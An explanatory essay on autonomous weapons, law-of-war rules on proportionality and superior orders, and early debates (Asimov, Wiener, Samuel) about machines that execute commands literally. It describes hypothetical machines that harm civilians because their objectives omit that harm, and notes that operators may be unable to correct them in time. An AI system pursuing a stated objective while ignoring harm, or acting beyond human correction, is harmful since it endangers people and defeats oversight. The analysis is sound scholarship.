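# Autonomous weapons and machines that follow commands without weighing the consequences

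## What it means for a weapon to follow a command

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets, such as trucks, radars or soldiers, without a person choosing each one. Someone still decides to launch it, and usually sets what kind of target it may attack, where, and for how long. But circumstances can change between the order and the strike. Much of the moral and legal argument about these weapons concerns whether the machine could ever deserve blame for what happens in that interval, who deserves the blame if it cannot, and how much it matters that the machine may never weigh the good a strike does against the harm.

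An autonomous weapon strikes when a sensor reading matches a stored "target profile", according to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). The sensors measure something in the surroundings, such as heat, shape, speed or a radar signal, and the profile might be the infrared signature of a type of military vehicle. The user therefore cannot tell in advance exactly what the weapon will hit, or when, or where. This does not require artificial intelligence. A landmine works the same way when it detects the pressure of a foot, and the ICRC counts mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons. The US Department of Defense, in *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), uses nearly the same definition and includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override, although it exempts mines from the policy. No treaty has settled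 the definition yet, and the Geneva talks will run for another two years, as A News reported in November 2026.

A remotely piloted drone may look identical to an autonomous one on the runway, but its operator watches a video feed, chooses the target and fires, sometimes from a thousand kilometres away. A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets or courses of action for people to approve, and is not itself a weapon. One example is the US military's Maven Smart System, a dashboard that merges intelligence for senior commanders. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote the US policy on autonomous weapons, said in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that he worries more about such tools than about rogue drone swarms, because people tend to trust an algorithm more than its reliability warrants. A commander who approves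 every suggestion without reading it makes the choice in form only, but could still refuse.

Autonomous weapons can be hard to distinguish from homing missiles. A "fire-and-forget" missile steers itself after launch without human control. The Department of Defense calls such a weapon semi-autonomous if an operator selected the individual target or a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. A model of tank does not count as a specific group, so an order to attack anything of a given type leaves the selection of targets to the weapon.

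In a hypothetical case, a commander orders a loitering munition, a small aircraft with a warhead that circles until it finds a target, to destroy any missile launcher inside an area of 4 square kilometres during the next two hours. It finds one beside a clinic with 12 people inside. The munition is an autonomous weapon because the commander specified a type of target rather than a particular launcher. If the commander had marked that launcher on a screen, the same munition would have been semi-autonomous, but the people in the clinic would have been in the same danger.

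### Weapons already in use

Horowitz told Schneider that about 40 militaries have fielded autonomous weapons since the early 1980s. He gave the example of the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that defends ships against missiles. According to *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare* (Horowitz, 2016), an operator of such a gun normally identifies each threat and fires at it, but when too many arrive at once, the operator switches to automatic mode, which hands targeting and firing to the computer, and keeps a switch to stop it. These guns have understandably drawn little opposition, since an incoming missile at sea has no civilians around it. The ICRC finds that militaries typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where civilians are absent and nearly always with a person supervising.

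The war in Ukraine has loosened those conditions, largely because of jamming. Many Ukrainian drones now have a "target lock", which Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone pilot, explains in El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*. The pilot finds a target by eye and marks it. If Russian jamming then cuts the radio link, the drone keeps tracking the target and finishes the attack. By the ICRC's definition this is not an autonomous weapon, since a person chose the target and the software only keeps the drone on it.

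Other drones can search for a target by themselves if contact drops after an operator has guided them to an area, according to an expert in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reported that by June 2026, AI-guided drones in Ukraine could increasingly choose their own targets under jamming. An officer of Ukraine's Azov corps told TWZ, in *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*, that the corps's long-range drones can recognise a type of vehicle and attack it with no operator involved. The unit's policy is still that an operator makes the final decision, so whether its drones act as autonomous weapons depends on a rule it could quickly drop.

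On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a gas station in the city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three people, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* gives a fuller account, based on a New York Times investigation. Operators sent the drone toward the gas station, and onboard software picked the aim point. The code was unencrypted, so investigators could read which classes of object the drone could attack. The software could recognise propane tanks, among other things. The drone failed to clear an apartment building, struck a wall and detonated near people sheltering below.

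*Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) applies the label "fully autonomous" too hastily. People chose the gas station, so the software selected a target only if one counts the tank as the target. If the target was the station, the software selected only a point on it. The three deaths resulted from a flight failure, so they are weak evidence about how well machines choose targets. They are better evidence that armies now send such weapons into cities.

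Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently Ukraine's defence minister, told the New York Times that Ukrainian quadcopters killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024, according to Tom's Hardware. If he is right, autonomous attacks are no longer limited to objects in empty places. Kakissis (2026) reported in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* that President Zelenskyy has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027.

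### Three ways to follow an order

Literal execution means doing exactly what an order says, without checking what its author meant or what will follow. In the invented case, the munition detects a launcher inside the box within the two hours and strikes it. Israel's Harpy, a loitering munition that hunts radars, works this way. Horowitz notes that it will destroy a radar on top of a school just as it would one on a military base. Literal execution also leads to more mundane mistakes, such as striking a burnt-out launcher or a good plywood copy as if it were a working one.

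Execution within fixed limits adds conditions that the weapon must meet whatever else the order contains. The Department of Defense requires autonomous weapons to complete their attacks within a time and an area consistent with the commander's intentions, and otherwise to break off or get further input from an operator. The launcher order has both limits, but they don't protect the people in the clinic because the launcher is within them. A list of protected sites, with a safety distance around each, might help, but a fixed limit protects only people whose presence someone foresaw. The munition holds off if someone entered the clinic's coordinates before the flight, but strikes if the clinic moved into an empty shop last week and nobody updated the list.

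Commander's intent is the purpose behind an order, which a subordinate is expected to serve when the wording no longer fits the situation. Suppose the commander wanted the launcher gone so that a convoy could pass in the evening. A human scout who found it beside a clinic might wait for it to drive away, radio back, or suggest another road. A machine could do the same only if it were given the purpose as well as the wording, and could work out which action serves that purpose best.

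Serving the commander's intent does not guarantee decent conduct. If the commander does not care about the clinic, an immediate strike fully serves that intent. The Department of Defense's definition of an "unintended engagement" lists the law of war and the commander's intent as separate standards for acceptable collateral damage.

Literalness also has advantages. Horowitz calls the Harpy potentially problematic but points out that it runs no complicated algorithm that would make it unpredictable, so the person who launches it can know what it will do. The ICRC, a far sterner critic of these weapons, wants a treaty to ban any whose effects a user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It would be harder for a weapon that can reinterpret its orders to meet that standard. But with the simpler weapon, the person giving the order has to think of the schools and clinics beforehand.

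### What "without regard to consequences" can mean

Critics who say that a machine kills without regard to consequences may mean any of at least three faults, and it is often unclear which.

The weapon may not predict the effects of a strike at all. Its software checks whether the object in view matches the target profile and does not take a nearby clinic into account. Oleksii Hetman, a military analyst consulted by UNN, describes current drone AI in roughly these terms, saying that it compares camera images with stored examples and steers toward a match without understanding the situation as an operator would.

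Or the machine may predict effects but give them no weight. Suppose engineers give the munition a model of its own blast so that it can approach from the angle most likely to wreck the launcher. The model also estimates that the clinic's near wall will collapse. If the targeting software doesn't use that estimate, the strike goes ahead as before, and the estimate only makes the log more accurate.

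A machine may also weigh the harm an order would cause and find it too great, but have no permission to act on that finding. If it sends a warning and jamming blocks the reply, the order remains in force.

Better sensors would help a munition that predicts nothing, but not one whose designers left civilian harm out of the calculation. A munition that already calculates correctly but may not stop needs new permissions, which only the people who command it can grant. Weighing consequences in the full sense means comparing the expected good and harm of an act before doing it, and changing course if the harm is too great. To do this, a weapon must predict the consequences, give weight to civilian harm, and be permitted to stop. From 2007, engineers tried to express the comparison in numbers.

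### What the law of war requires of an attack

International humanitarian law, the body of law that governs conduct in armed conflict, contains three rules that matter most here.

The rule of distinction allows attackers to aim only at fighters and military objectives. The launcher is an easy case because, like tanks and warships, it is military by nature. The ICRC gives harder cases. A utility truck that soldiers have borrowed looks like one carrying a fleeing family. A soldier laying down a rifle to surrender may produce much the same sensor readings as one about to shoulder it.

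Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker expects. It does not forbid all civilian deaths, and it sets no numerical limit. The civilian harm here includes harm to the 12 people in the clinic and foreseeable later harm, such as patients having nowhere to go next week. The military advantage is what the attacker gains from destroying this launcher today, which is greater if the launcher is about to fire on a brigade than if it has no missiles left.

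Precautions are the feasible steps that attackers must take to spare civilians. They must verify the target, choose the means and timing that endanger civilians least, give warning where circumstances permit, and call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or the harm would be excessive. The ICRC interprets this duty as one that instructions issued in advance do not satisfy alone.

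A target profile can help with distinction, but proportionality requires weighing consequences, and the ICRC insists that people must do that. Since the user of an autonomous weapon does not know where it will strike, the user has to judge, when activating it, every strike that could occur across the whole area and period, including foreseeable changes. For the launcher order, that means every spot in 4 square kilometres where a launcher might park in the next two hours, including one beside the clinic. On this view, if the commander made an error, it was before take-off. The ICRC would go further and have a treaty confine these weapons to places without civilians.

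Horowitz offered Schneider a more reassuring comparison. Pilots have long fired radar-seeking missiles without knowing what the radar stands on, and those missiles are far more accurate than the area bombing that came before. This is a fair point about accuracy, but it helps less with the launcher, where a perfectly accurate hit would itself endanger the people next door. Executing a command literally can still be lawful if a person has weighed the consequences well enough in advance. But the duty to call off an attack continues after launch, and nobody can call off a munition that is out of radio contact.

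### Causing harm and deserving blame

If the munition strikes and people in the clinic die, the munition caused their deaths. So did the commander and the manufacturer and, in a weaker sense, the crew that parked there. Causal responsibility requires so little that even a loose roof tile can have it.

Legal responsibility is liability under some body of law, and it can fall on someone who did nothing wrong, as when a company pays for damage that an employee did. Criminal law usually requires a guilty mind, or *mens rea*. According to the reference entry *Warfare* (2026), a machine has none, and every present-day weapon is a tool used by an operator, even if the operator only switches it on. That makes the operator the more likely defendant. The entry acknowledges that this may be unfair to the operator when the machine does something that nobody predicted.

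Someone is morally responsible for an act when it is appropriate to blame or praise them for it. Philosophers disagree about the details but usually require control, knowledge and an ability to respond to moral reasons. A sleepwalker who knocks over a lamp lacks control. A nurse who injects the wrong drug from a mislabelled vial lacks knowledge, and is not to blame unless they should have checked. A toddler who hits the baby may have control and some knowledge, but cannot understand why the baby's pain is a reason to stop.

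The munition has control of a sort, because it steers and by then nobody else can. The closest it comes to knowledge is matching an image to a profile. It cannot respond to moral reasons, because under literal execution no fact about the people in the clinic could change what it does. A list of protected sites can make it behave as if such facts mattered, but if someone had mistyped the coordinates, the same list would turn it away from an empty field. The commander can respond to moral reasons, but may never have heard of the clinic and may be unable to intervene after launch. A soldier in the munition's place, with the same order and the clinic in plain view, could have control, knowledge and the ability to respond to moral reasons, and the order would not take any of them away.

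## Why obeying orders does not excuse a soldier, 1921 to 1998

A soldier accused of an unlawful killing can plead superior orders, the defence that they were only obeying a command. If courts always accepted this plea, only the person who gave the first order could be guilty, and that person is often dead or out of reach. But rejecting it every time would force privates to settle points of law under fire, and they could go to prison for getting one wrong. Over the twentieth century, judges and diplomats arrived at a compromise that lets soldiers assume an order is lawful unless it is manifestly unlawful, meaning that its illegality would be obvious to an ordinary soldier.

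### The lifeboats of the Llandovery Castle

On 27 June 1918 a German submarine torpedoed the Canadian hospital ship Llandovery Castle. Of the 258 people on board, 234 died, according to Papers Past's *War Criminals*, a newspaper report from the time. After the ship sank, the submarine fired on survivors in the lifeboats. Under the terms of the Treaty of Versailles, Germany tried such cases in its own supreme court in Leipzig. The submarine's commander, Helmut Patzig, had fled, so in July 1921 the court tried two of his officers, Ludwig Dithmar and John Boldt.

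The officers had some reason for hope, because six weeks earlier the same court had acquitted Karl Neumann, who had torpedoed another hospital ship, the Dover Castle. A semi-official statement from Berlin, in a report preserved by Papers Past, attributed the acquittal solely to his obedience to an order and added that the court had not decided whether the order was legal. Britain's Attorney-General said in a reply printed in Hansard (1921) that, as he understood the German rule, orders were a valid defence unless the accused knew that the act was unlawful and that the superior knew it too.

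Dithmar and Boldt lost anyway. Just Security's *Unlawful Orders and Killing Shipwrecked Boat Strike Survivors* quotes the judgment at length. The court accepted that subordinates need not question an order and can assume it is legal. But they lose that protection when everyone, including the accused, knows the order to be "without any doubt whatever against the law". The judges thought such cases would be rare, but that shooting defenceless people in lifeboats was one of them and the officers should have refused.

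The court punished the two men lightly, convicting them of manslaughter instead of murder and giving them four years each without hard labour, as The New York Times' *4 Years for Sinking a Hospital Ship* (1921) reported. Both soon escaped with the help of supporters, according to the Doughboy Foundation's *The Great War Atrocity That Changed War Crimes Prosecutions Forever*. A British court in Hamburg applied similar reasoning in 1945, when it tried the crew of another U-boat, who had attacked the survivors of a Greek ship, the Peleus, with a machine gun and grenades. The court's legal adviser granted that no sailor carries a library of international law, but thought it would be obvious even to "the most rudimentary intelligence" that this command was unlawful. The court sentenced the commander and two others to death.

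Another of the accused, Lenz, had taken the machine gun from a sailor and fired it himself. According to the ICRC's extract from the case, he considered the sailor unworthy to be trusted with such an order. He plainly used his own judgment about who should carry out the order, whatever he told himself about judging the order itself.

### Nuremberg and "moral choice"

The charter of the Nuremberg tribunal, which tried the leaders of Nazi Germany, ruled out superior orders as a defence but let judges reduce a sentence because of them. The tribunal added its own test, which the International Law Commission, the UN's legal drafting body, summarized in *Principles of International Law Recognized in the Charter of the Nürnberg Tribunal* (1950). Under Principle IV, an order does not relieve a person of responsibility "provided a moral choice was in fact possible to him".

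The condition is easy to read too generously, because nearly everyone who disobeys an order suffers some penalty. One of the later American tribunals at Nuremberg, in a judgment reproduced by the Mazal Library, compared the harm done by obeying with the harm the subordinate would suffer by refusing. A soldier who kills someone known to be innocent is not excused because refusing would have meant a few days of confinement. A soldier who acted under a real threat has no excuse for continuing the crime once the threat has passed.

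In the debate recorded in *Formulation of the Nürnberg Principles* (1950), members of the International Law Commission disagreed about whether superior orders could remove responsibility for a crime. James Brierly held that no country recognised them as a defence once a crime had been committed. Faris el-Khoury answered that in his country's law, which drew on Islamic law, an order from a chief with the power to enforce it might remove responsibility. In *Ordine guidance, ordine coercion*, Vallini (2026) distinguishes orders that guide a subordinate from orders that coerce one, and argues that neither kind ever justifies a crime. At most, an order can excuse the person who obeyed it, because of duress, a mistake about the facts or the law, or obedience so instinctive that it deserves its own defence.

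Principle IV covers a soldier forced to obey at gunpoint well enough, but it gives much less guidance about one who faces no threat and simply trusts his captain, which is roughly how Lieutenant William Calley described himself.

### My Lai and the person of ordinary sense

On 16 March 1968 an American infantry company entered the Vietnamese village of My Lai expecting an enemy battalion and no civilians. It met no hostile fire, and William Calley's platoon found only unarmed villagers. The company killed several hundred people. In 1971 a court-martial convicted Calley of murdering at least 22 of them, and the U.S. Court of Military Appeals upheld the conviction in *United States v. William L. Calley, Jr* (1973).

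Calley testified that his captain, Ernest Medina, had told the troops to kill every living thing in the village. Medina denied it, and said that when someone asked about women and children he had told the men to use common sense. Other witnesses gave some support to each version, and the verdict does not show which one the jury believed. The answer mattered less because the trial judge had instructed the jury that any order to kill unresisting people in American custody was illegal. Such an order could excuse Calley only if he did not know it was illegal and "a man of ordinary sense and understanding" would not have known either. The judge explained that a soldier is a reasoning agent who must respond "not as a machine, but as a person".

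Calley's lawyers argued that this standard was unfair to soldiers of less than ordinary understanding. Chief Judge Darden agreed in his dissent. He wanted a jury to be sure both that almost every member of the armed forces would have immediately recognised the order as illegal and that this soldier should have, given his age, rank, intelligence and training. Judge Quinn replied that an order to kill infants was so obviously illegal that no choice of wording could have helped Calley. Quinn was surely right, since Calley admitted knowing that prisoners must be treated with respect. Darden's objection is stronger in less clear cases. Judge Duncan, who voted to uphold the conviction, conceded that every objective test risks injustice to the soldier with "the slowest wit and quickest obedience", and armies deliberately train soldiers to obey quickly.

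A subordinate who understands the commander's intent can do more harm than one who misunderstands it, as one exchange in the evidence shows. Calley left a private, Paul Meadlo, with a group of 30 to 40 villagers and told him, "You know what to do." Meadlo guarded them. When Calley came back and asked why they were not dead, Meadlo said he had not known that Calley meant him to kill them. Then both men opened fire. A US naval handbook quoted by Just Security now tells personnel not to read an order as implicitly authorising a violation when another reading is reasonably available.

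The court-martial sentenced Calley to life. A day later, President Nixon had him released from the stockade to his quarters. The general who reviewed the case cut the sentence to twenty years, according to the Fifth Circuit's *Calley v. Callaway* (1975). Calley was the only soldier convicted for the massacre.

### The three conditions of Article 33

In 1998 states adopted the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court. Under its Article 33, a person who commits a crime on orders remains responsible unless all of these conditions hold:

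- the person had a legal obligation to obey the government or superior who gave the order;
- the person did not know that the order was unlawful; and
- the order was not manifestly unlawful.

Under Article 33, orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity are always manifestly unlawful, so the defence of superior orders is available mainly for war crimes. Just Security cites the article as confirming that superior orders are no defence at all, but the text allows this narrow exception.

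The opening for this defence was a diplomatic compromise. According to Articles of War's *Al Hassan Symposium*, one camp at the Rome conference wanted to rule out the defence for all international crimes. Another, led by the United States, worried about soldiers who could not assess an order in the confusion of battle. The court first ruled on the article in its judgment against Al Hassan, who had served the armed group that ruled Timbuktu, and spent three of the 822 pages on it. It limited the defence to people who commit a crime themselves and denied it to those who only assist. Articles of War objects that a soldier who arranges supplies from a distant command centre may find it harder to recognise the crime than the soldier who pulls the trigger does. That objection seems right, and nearly all modern attacks involve people in the supply officer's position.

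Soldiers can be excused for obeying many unlawful orders because those orders are not "manifestly" unlawful. An order to shoot the patients in a clinic is manifestly unlawful. An order to destroy a missile launcher parked beside the clinic may also be unlawful because it is disproportionate, but a soldier who does not know what the launcher threatens can hardly tell. Soldiers are therefore expected to recognise a massacre, while the people who plan attacks are mostly responsible for weighing harm against military advantage.

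### When American and German soldiers may refuse

American soldiers must refuse an order that they know to be illegal or that is clearly illegal. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual gives firing on the shipwrecked as its example and cites the Llandovery Castle case. But the manual also says that subordinates may presume orders are lawful and need not screen them for doubtful points of law. Disobeying an unlawful order is not an offence, so in principle an American soldier who receives an order that is illegal, but not obviously so, escapes punishment whether or not they obey it.

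A soldier who refuses an order cannot be sure that a court will later agree with him. During the Calley affair, Time's *The Clamor Over Calley* reported that a soldier who disobeyed had to prove at his court-martial that the order was illegal, and rarely succeeded.

Press reports that Just Security examined describe a case like the Manual's example. On 2 September 2025, according to the reports, an American admiral ordered a second strike on a suspected drug boat in the Caribbean, killing two men who were clinging to the wreck. He was reportedly carrying out a directive from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to kill everybody aboard. Just Security's experts concluded that both orders, as reported, were clearly unlawful under human rights law. They thought the law of war did not apply because they saw no armed conflict.

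West Germany wrote its rule in the 1950s, when the Nazi oath of unconditional obedience to Hitler was a recent memory. A bill before the Bundestag required soldiers to carry out orders conscientiously, completely and without delay, but forbade them to obey if doing so would be a crime. The Soldiers Act of 1956 kept that prohibition. A soldier who obeys a criminal order is guilty only if he recognises the crime or if it is obvious from the circumstances known to him. This is close to the American test, but it starts from what the accused soldier knew, while the American test refers to what a person of ordinary sense would know.

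The larger difference is that German soldiers may refuse an order that violates human dignity or serves no official purpose, even when carrying it out would not be a crime. Grimal and Pollard's *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders* says that under German doctrine soldiers should not carry out such orders, but the statute only permits them to refuse. German military criminal law also protects a soldier who refuses an order because he mistakenly believes, through no fault of his own, that obeying it would be a crime. American law offers no protection as clear to a soldier who refuses in good faith but turns out to be wrong. Grimal and Pollard also ask which country's rule a machine should follow.

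### What a commander must have known

A commander who orders a war crime is guilty of ordering it, whatever happens to the soldier who obeyed. A separate doctrine, command responsibility, makes commanders liable for crimes they did not order but failed to prevent or punish.

The doctrine of command responsibility took its modern form in the case of General Tomoyuki Yamashita, the Japanese commander in the Philippines, whose troops massacred civilians in Manila and elsewhere. In December 1945 an American military commission convicted him of failing to control them, without finding that he had ordered the killings. The prosecution argued that he must have known about crimes so widespread. The defence answered that American attacks had wrecked his communications. The US Supreme Court upheld the commission's authority to try him. Justice Frank Murphy dissented, objecting that the United States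 was blaming a general for disorder that its own forces had set out to create. The US Army hanged Yamashita in February 1946.

If Yamashita did not know about his troops' crimes, his conviction comes close to punishing him for his rank. American judges were more lenient with American officers. At Medina's court-martial in 1971, the judge told the jury that a commander must have had actual knowledge of the killings to be guilty, and the jury acquitted him.

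Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander is responsible for crimes by forces under his or her effective control if the commander knew of them or, "owing to the circumstances at the time, should have known". A general who avoids reading reports can therefore still be responsible. The commander must also have failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent the crimes, stop them or refer them for prosecution, and the crimes must result from a failure to exercise proper control. For civilian superiors, a prosecutor must show that they knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them, which is harder to prove. In both cases a subordinate must have committed a crime, which makes the doctrine hard to extend to machines.

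### Deferring to a fair authority

These rules concern how soldiers fight. Courts have not held ordinary soldiers responsible for taking part in a war their country should not be fighting, and philosophers disagree about whether those soldiers are morally to blame.

In *On Following Orders in an Unjust War* (2007), David Estlund argues that a soldier can be right to obey orders to fight in an unjust war, and may even have a duty to, if the state made an honest mistake. The state must have decided on war through a fair process that took real care over whether the war was just. Estlund compares the soldier to a jailer who believes a prisoner is innocent. If the trial was fair, most people think the jailer should not unlock the cell, because a decent procedure has settled the matter and could not work if every jailer retried the case. His argument does not justify obedience by soldiers of a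 dictator who never considered whether the war was just, or by anyone ordered to commit an atrocity.

Jeff McMahan argues in *Killing in War* (2009) that soldiers are responsible for whether the cause they kill for is just. People who defend themselves against a wrongful invasion have done nothing to lose their right not to be killed, and the invader's government cannot take that right away by giving an order. Soldiers in an unjust war may well be frightened or deceived, but McMahan treats these as excuses, which reduce blame for a wrong without making the act permissible. He does not conclude that courts should prosecute every such soldier, because he thinks the law of war has to serve purposes that the underlying morality does not.

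The main question is whether a fair procedure in one country can settle what its soldiers may do to people in another. Estlund's jailer example seems less helpful here, because the prisoner had a hearing and the people being invaded did not. McMahan's argument is stronger on this point. But Estlund is right that a soldier's private judgment may be worse than that of a careful institution, and military lawyers have long feared what would happen if every soldier relied on his own. In 1867 an American court warned that an army would become "a debating school" if its members could question every order.

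Shulkitas (2026), in *The Discipline of Refusal*, proposes a middle course between obedience and refusal. An officer who thinks a lawful order threatens the constitution should object in writing and send a copy to an inspector general, but the commander still decides whether to proceed. This might work against slow damage to institutions, but it doesn't protect someone whom the order will kill within the hour.

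### What people at the end of the chain have done

Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot, saw the killing at My Lai from the air. He landed between American soldiers and a group of villagers, told his crew to fire on the Americans if they shot at the villagers, and got other helicopters to carry the villagers away. He then reported the massacre, which helped bring about an order to stop it. Nobody had ordered Thompson to kill anyone. His case shows that a person on the spot can do much more than decline to take part, even against officers who outrank him.

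Stanislav Petrov's case is different, and people often misremember it. He departed from a reporting procedure, but nobody had ordered him to fire. On 26 September 1983 he was the duty officer in a Soviet bunker when the early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The system had mistaken sunlight reflected off clouds for launches. According to Arab News, Petrov broke protocol by declining to report the alert as a confirmed strike. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve hundreds or thousands of missiles. Arab News credits him with preventing a retaliatory strike, but nobody can know that, since leaders above him would still have had to decide whether to launch one. He did spare them a false confirmation that they would have had only minutes to assess.

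Thompson and Petrov were not typical. Most of the soldiers at My Lai took part in the killing or did nothing to stop it. It is uncertain how much of this was obedience, because the witnesses disagreed about what Medina had ordered. But at the irrigation ditch on the east side of the village, Calley explicitly ordered his men to shoot between 75 and 100 people they had herded there. James Dursi refused to fire, and Robert Maples refused to hand over his machine gun. Meadlo fired alongside Calley, and the other two men's refusals did not save the people in the ditch.

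## Early arguments about machines that do exactly what they are told, 1942 to 2003

James Dursi and Robert Maples refused orders at My Lai although the army had trained them to obey. In his 1942 story "Runaround", the American science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov had already given imaginary robots a duty to refuse orders to harm people. Three laws govern every robot in the story. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. The Second Law requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. The Third requires it to protect itself unless doing so conflicts with the first two.

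Asimov's Second Law rules out literal execution, because a robot has to predict the results of an order to tell whether it conflicts with the First Law. But the robot does not weigh harms against benefits, since a single foreseeable injury cancels the order, however much good it would do. The rule of proportionality, in contrast, permits some attacks that will kill civilians. Asimov's robot would refuse to destroy a launcher beside a clinic, and would also refuse if the launcher stood in an empty desert with its crew aboard. If the launcher were about to fire on a town, the First Law's clause about inaction would forbid the robot to leave it alone, and the laws as written give no way to choose between the two harms.

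In "Runaround", a robot follows its instructions and produces a result nobody wanted. Two men on Mercury carelessly order it to fetch selenium without mentioning that their lives depend on it. The selenium pool is dangerous to the robot, and because the robot was expensive, its makers had strengthened its Third Law, which requires it to protect itself. At a certain distance from the pool, the weak order and the strong self-protection balance, and the robot circles there for hours. One of the men finally walks out into the lethal heat so that the First Law will override everything else.

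### Wiener's victory on points

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In 1949 he drafted an essay for The New York Times predicting that machines would do what people ask "and not what we ought to ask them to do". The editor asked for changes and the essay never ran, according to Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer*.

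Eleven years later Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, made the argument at length in Science. He first disputed the belief that nothing comes out of a machine except what people put in, and that it must therefore always stay under their control. Checkers programs could already beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of practice. People might eventually work out why such a machine had made its choices, but by then it could have finished the task. He compared them to a driver with perfect brakes who reacts too slowly to avoid hitting a wall.

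An off switch does not solve this problem, because the operator also has to know when to use it. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who has sound muscles but cannot stand because he receives no signals about where his limbs are. He also gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. The owner goes bankrupt making bottles he cannot sell before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

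Wiener thought that learning machines might well come to control the launch of nuclear weapons. They would have to train on war games, because fighting enough real nuclear wars for them to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. A war game needs rules for deciding who has won. If those rules differ from what the country wants, the machine may achieve "a nominal victory on points" in a war the country does not survive. Wiener concluded that when a machine acts too fast for anyone to intervene, people had better be sure beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". The ICRC now asks much the same of commanders before they activate an autonomous weapon.

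### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer who had written the best-known checkers program, replied in Science on 16 September 1960. "A machine is not a genie," he wrote, in a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that a machine does not work by magic, has no will, and, apart from the occasional malfunction, puts out nothing that has not been put in. Any intentions it seems to have belong to its programmer, who specified either the intentions themselves or the rules for deriving them. According to Samuel, anyone who disagrees must either believe in magic or believe that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

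Samuel's own program makes it hard to accept that nothing new comes out of a machine. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* explains that he gave the program the rules of the game, a sense of direction and an incomplete list of features that might matter. He did not know how much weight each feature should have, or even whether it counted for or against a player. In 8 or 10 hours of play, the program could learn to play better than the person who wrote it. It used a method Samuel had given it to find weights that were new to him.

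He could answer that the program derived those weights using his rules, so they were still indirectly his intentions. But a derived intention may be one that the programmer never had and would reject on seeing it. If a munition ordered to destroy launchers attacks through the wall of a clinic, it is odd to say that the commander intended that route.

Samuel still seems right about will. A checkers program does not want anything, and Wiener rather invited the reply by comparing machines to clever Greek slaves who came to dominate their Roman masters. The war-game argument doesn't need a will, though. A machine that wins on points and loses the country is carrying out intentions that somebody specified in advance, exactly as Samuel described. They were simply the wrong intentions, and the machine was too fast for anyone to correct them. So Samuel can be right about what machines are while Wiener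 is right about the harm they may do. (Whether a machine without a will can be blamed for that harm is a separate question, which philosophers have argued over since 2004.)

Samuel did not change his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the technology "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Almost two decades later, commenting on one of Wiener's early papers, Samuel (1981) accused him of having developed "an almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation. Yet he endorsed that paper's remark that machines are dangerous only because they give material form to human "stupidities and shortcomings", not because they have a will of their own. The two men agreed on that point, which the war game illustrates well, and their remaining disagreement was mostly about how much to worry.

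### The monkey's paw

Wiener returned to the subject in his book *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), where he retold W. W. Jacobs's horror story "The Monkey's Paw". A father wishes on a magic paw for £200. Soon a man from his son's factory brings him £200 in condolence money because the son has died in an accident there. Wiener observed that this kind of magic grants what you ask for, not what you should have asked for. He expected automation to be just as literal. A machine set to win a war game would pursue victory even if that meant exterminating its own side, unless the programmer had included survival in the definition of victory.

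He also doubted that "failsafe" design would be enough. An engineer can design a pump to empty itself instead of exploding when it breaks, but only after recognising that it could explode. Similarly, a list of protected sites covers only the sites someone thought to include.

Wiener suspected that some people liked automation because it let them avoid responsibility for terrible decisions. Armies issue some blank cartridges to firing squads so that no soldier can be certain of having killed. Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportation of Jews to Nazi death camps, blamed his superiors at his trial. Wiener expected the official who pushed the button in an atomic war to soothe his conscience in much the same way. Samuel's position is the better defence against this excuse, because if every intention in the machine comes from a person, nobody can blame the machine for intending something else.

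### What a stated objective leaves out

The mechanism behind Wiener's warning is easy to write down. In his account, a simple checkers program gives every legal move a "figure of merit". It scores the move on features such as command of the board, mobility and number of pieces, multiplies each score by a weight, and adds up the results. The weights might be in the ratio 9:4:4. For any possible action *a*, the total is

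U(a) = w₁x₁(a) + w₂x₂(a) + … + wₙxₙ(a)

where each *x* is a feature that the program measures and each *w* is its weight. The program chooses the action with the highest total.

Let h(a) be the number of civilians an action would kill, and suppose that no feature in the formula depends on it, so its weight is effectively zero. If action *a* scores higher than action *b* by any margin, the machine chooses *a*, whether h(a) is zero or a million. The machine is indifferent to civilians rather than hostile, and would spare them if that scored slightly better.

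Suppose the munition has a 92% chance of destroying the launcher if it attacks from the north and a 90% chance if it attacks from the south. The northern attack would also kill the 12 people in the clinic, and the southern one would kill nobody. A machine that maximises the chance of destroying the launcher attacks from the north, because that chance is two percentage points higher. If the engineers subtract a penalty λ for each expected death, the northern attack scores 0.92 − 12λ and the southern one still scores 0.90. The machine then attacks from the south if λ exceeds 0.02 ÷ 12, or about 0.0017.

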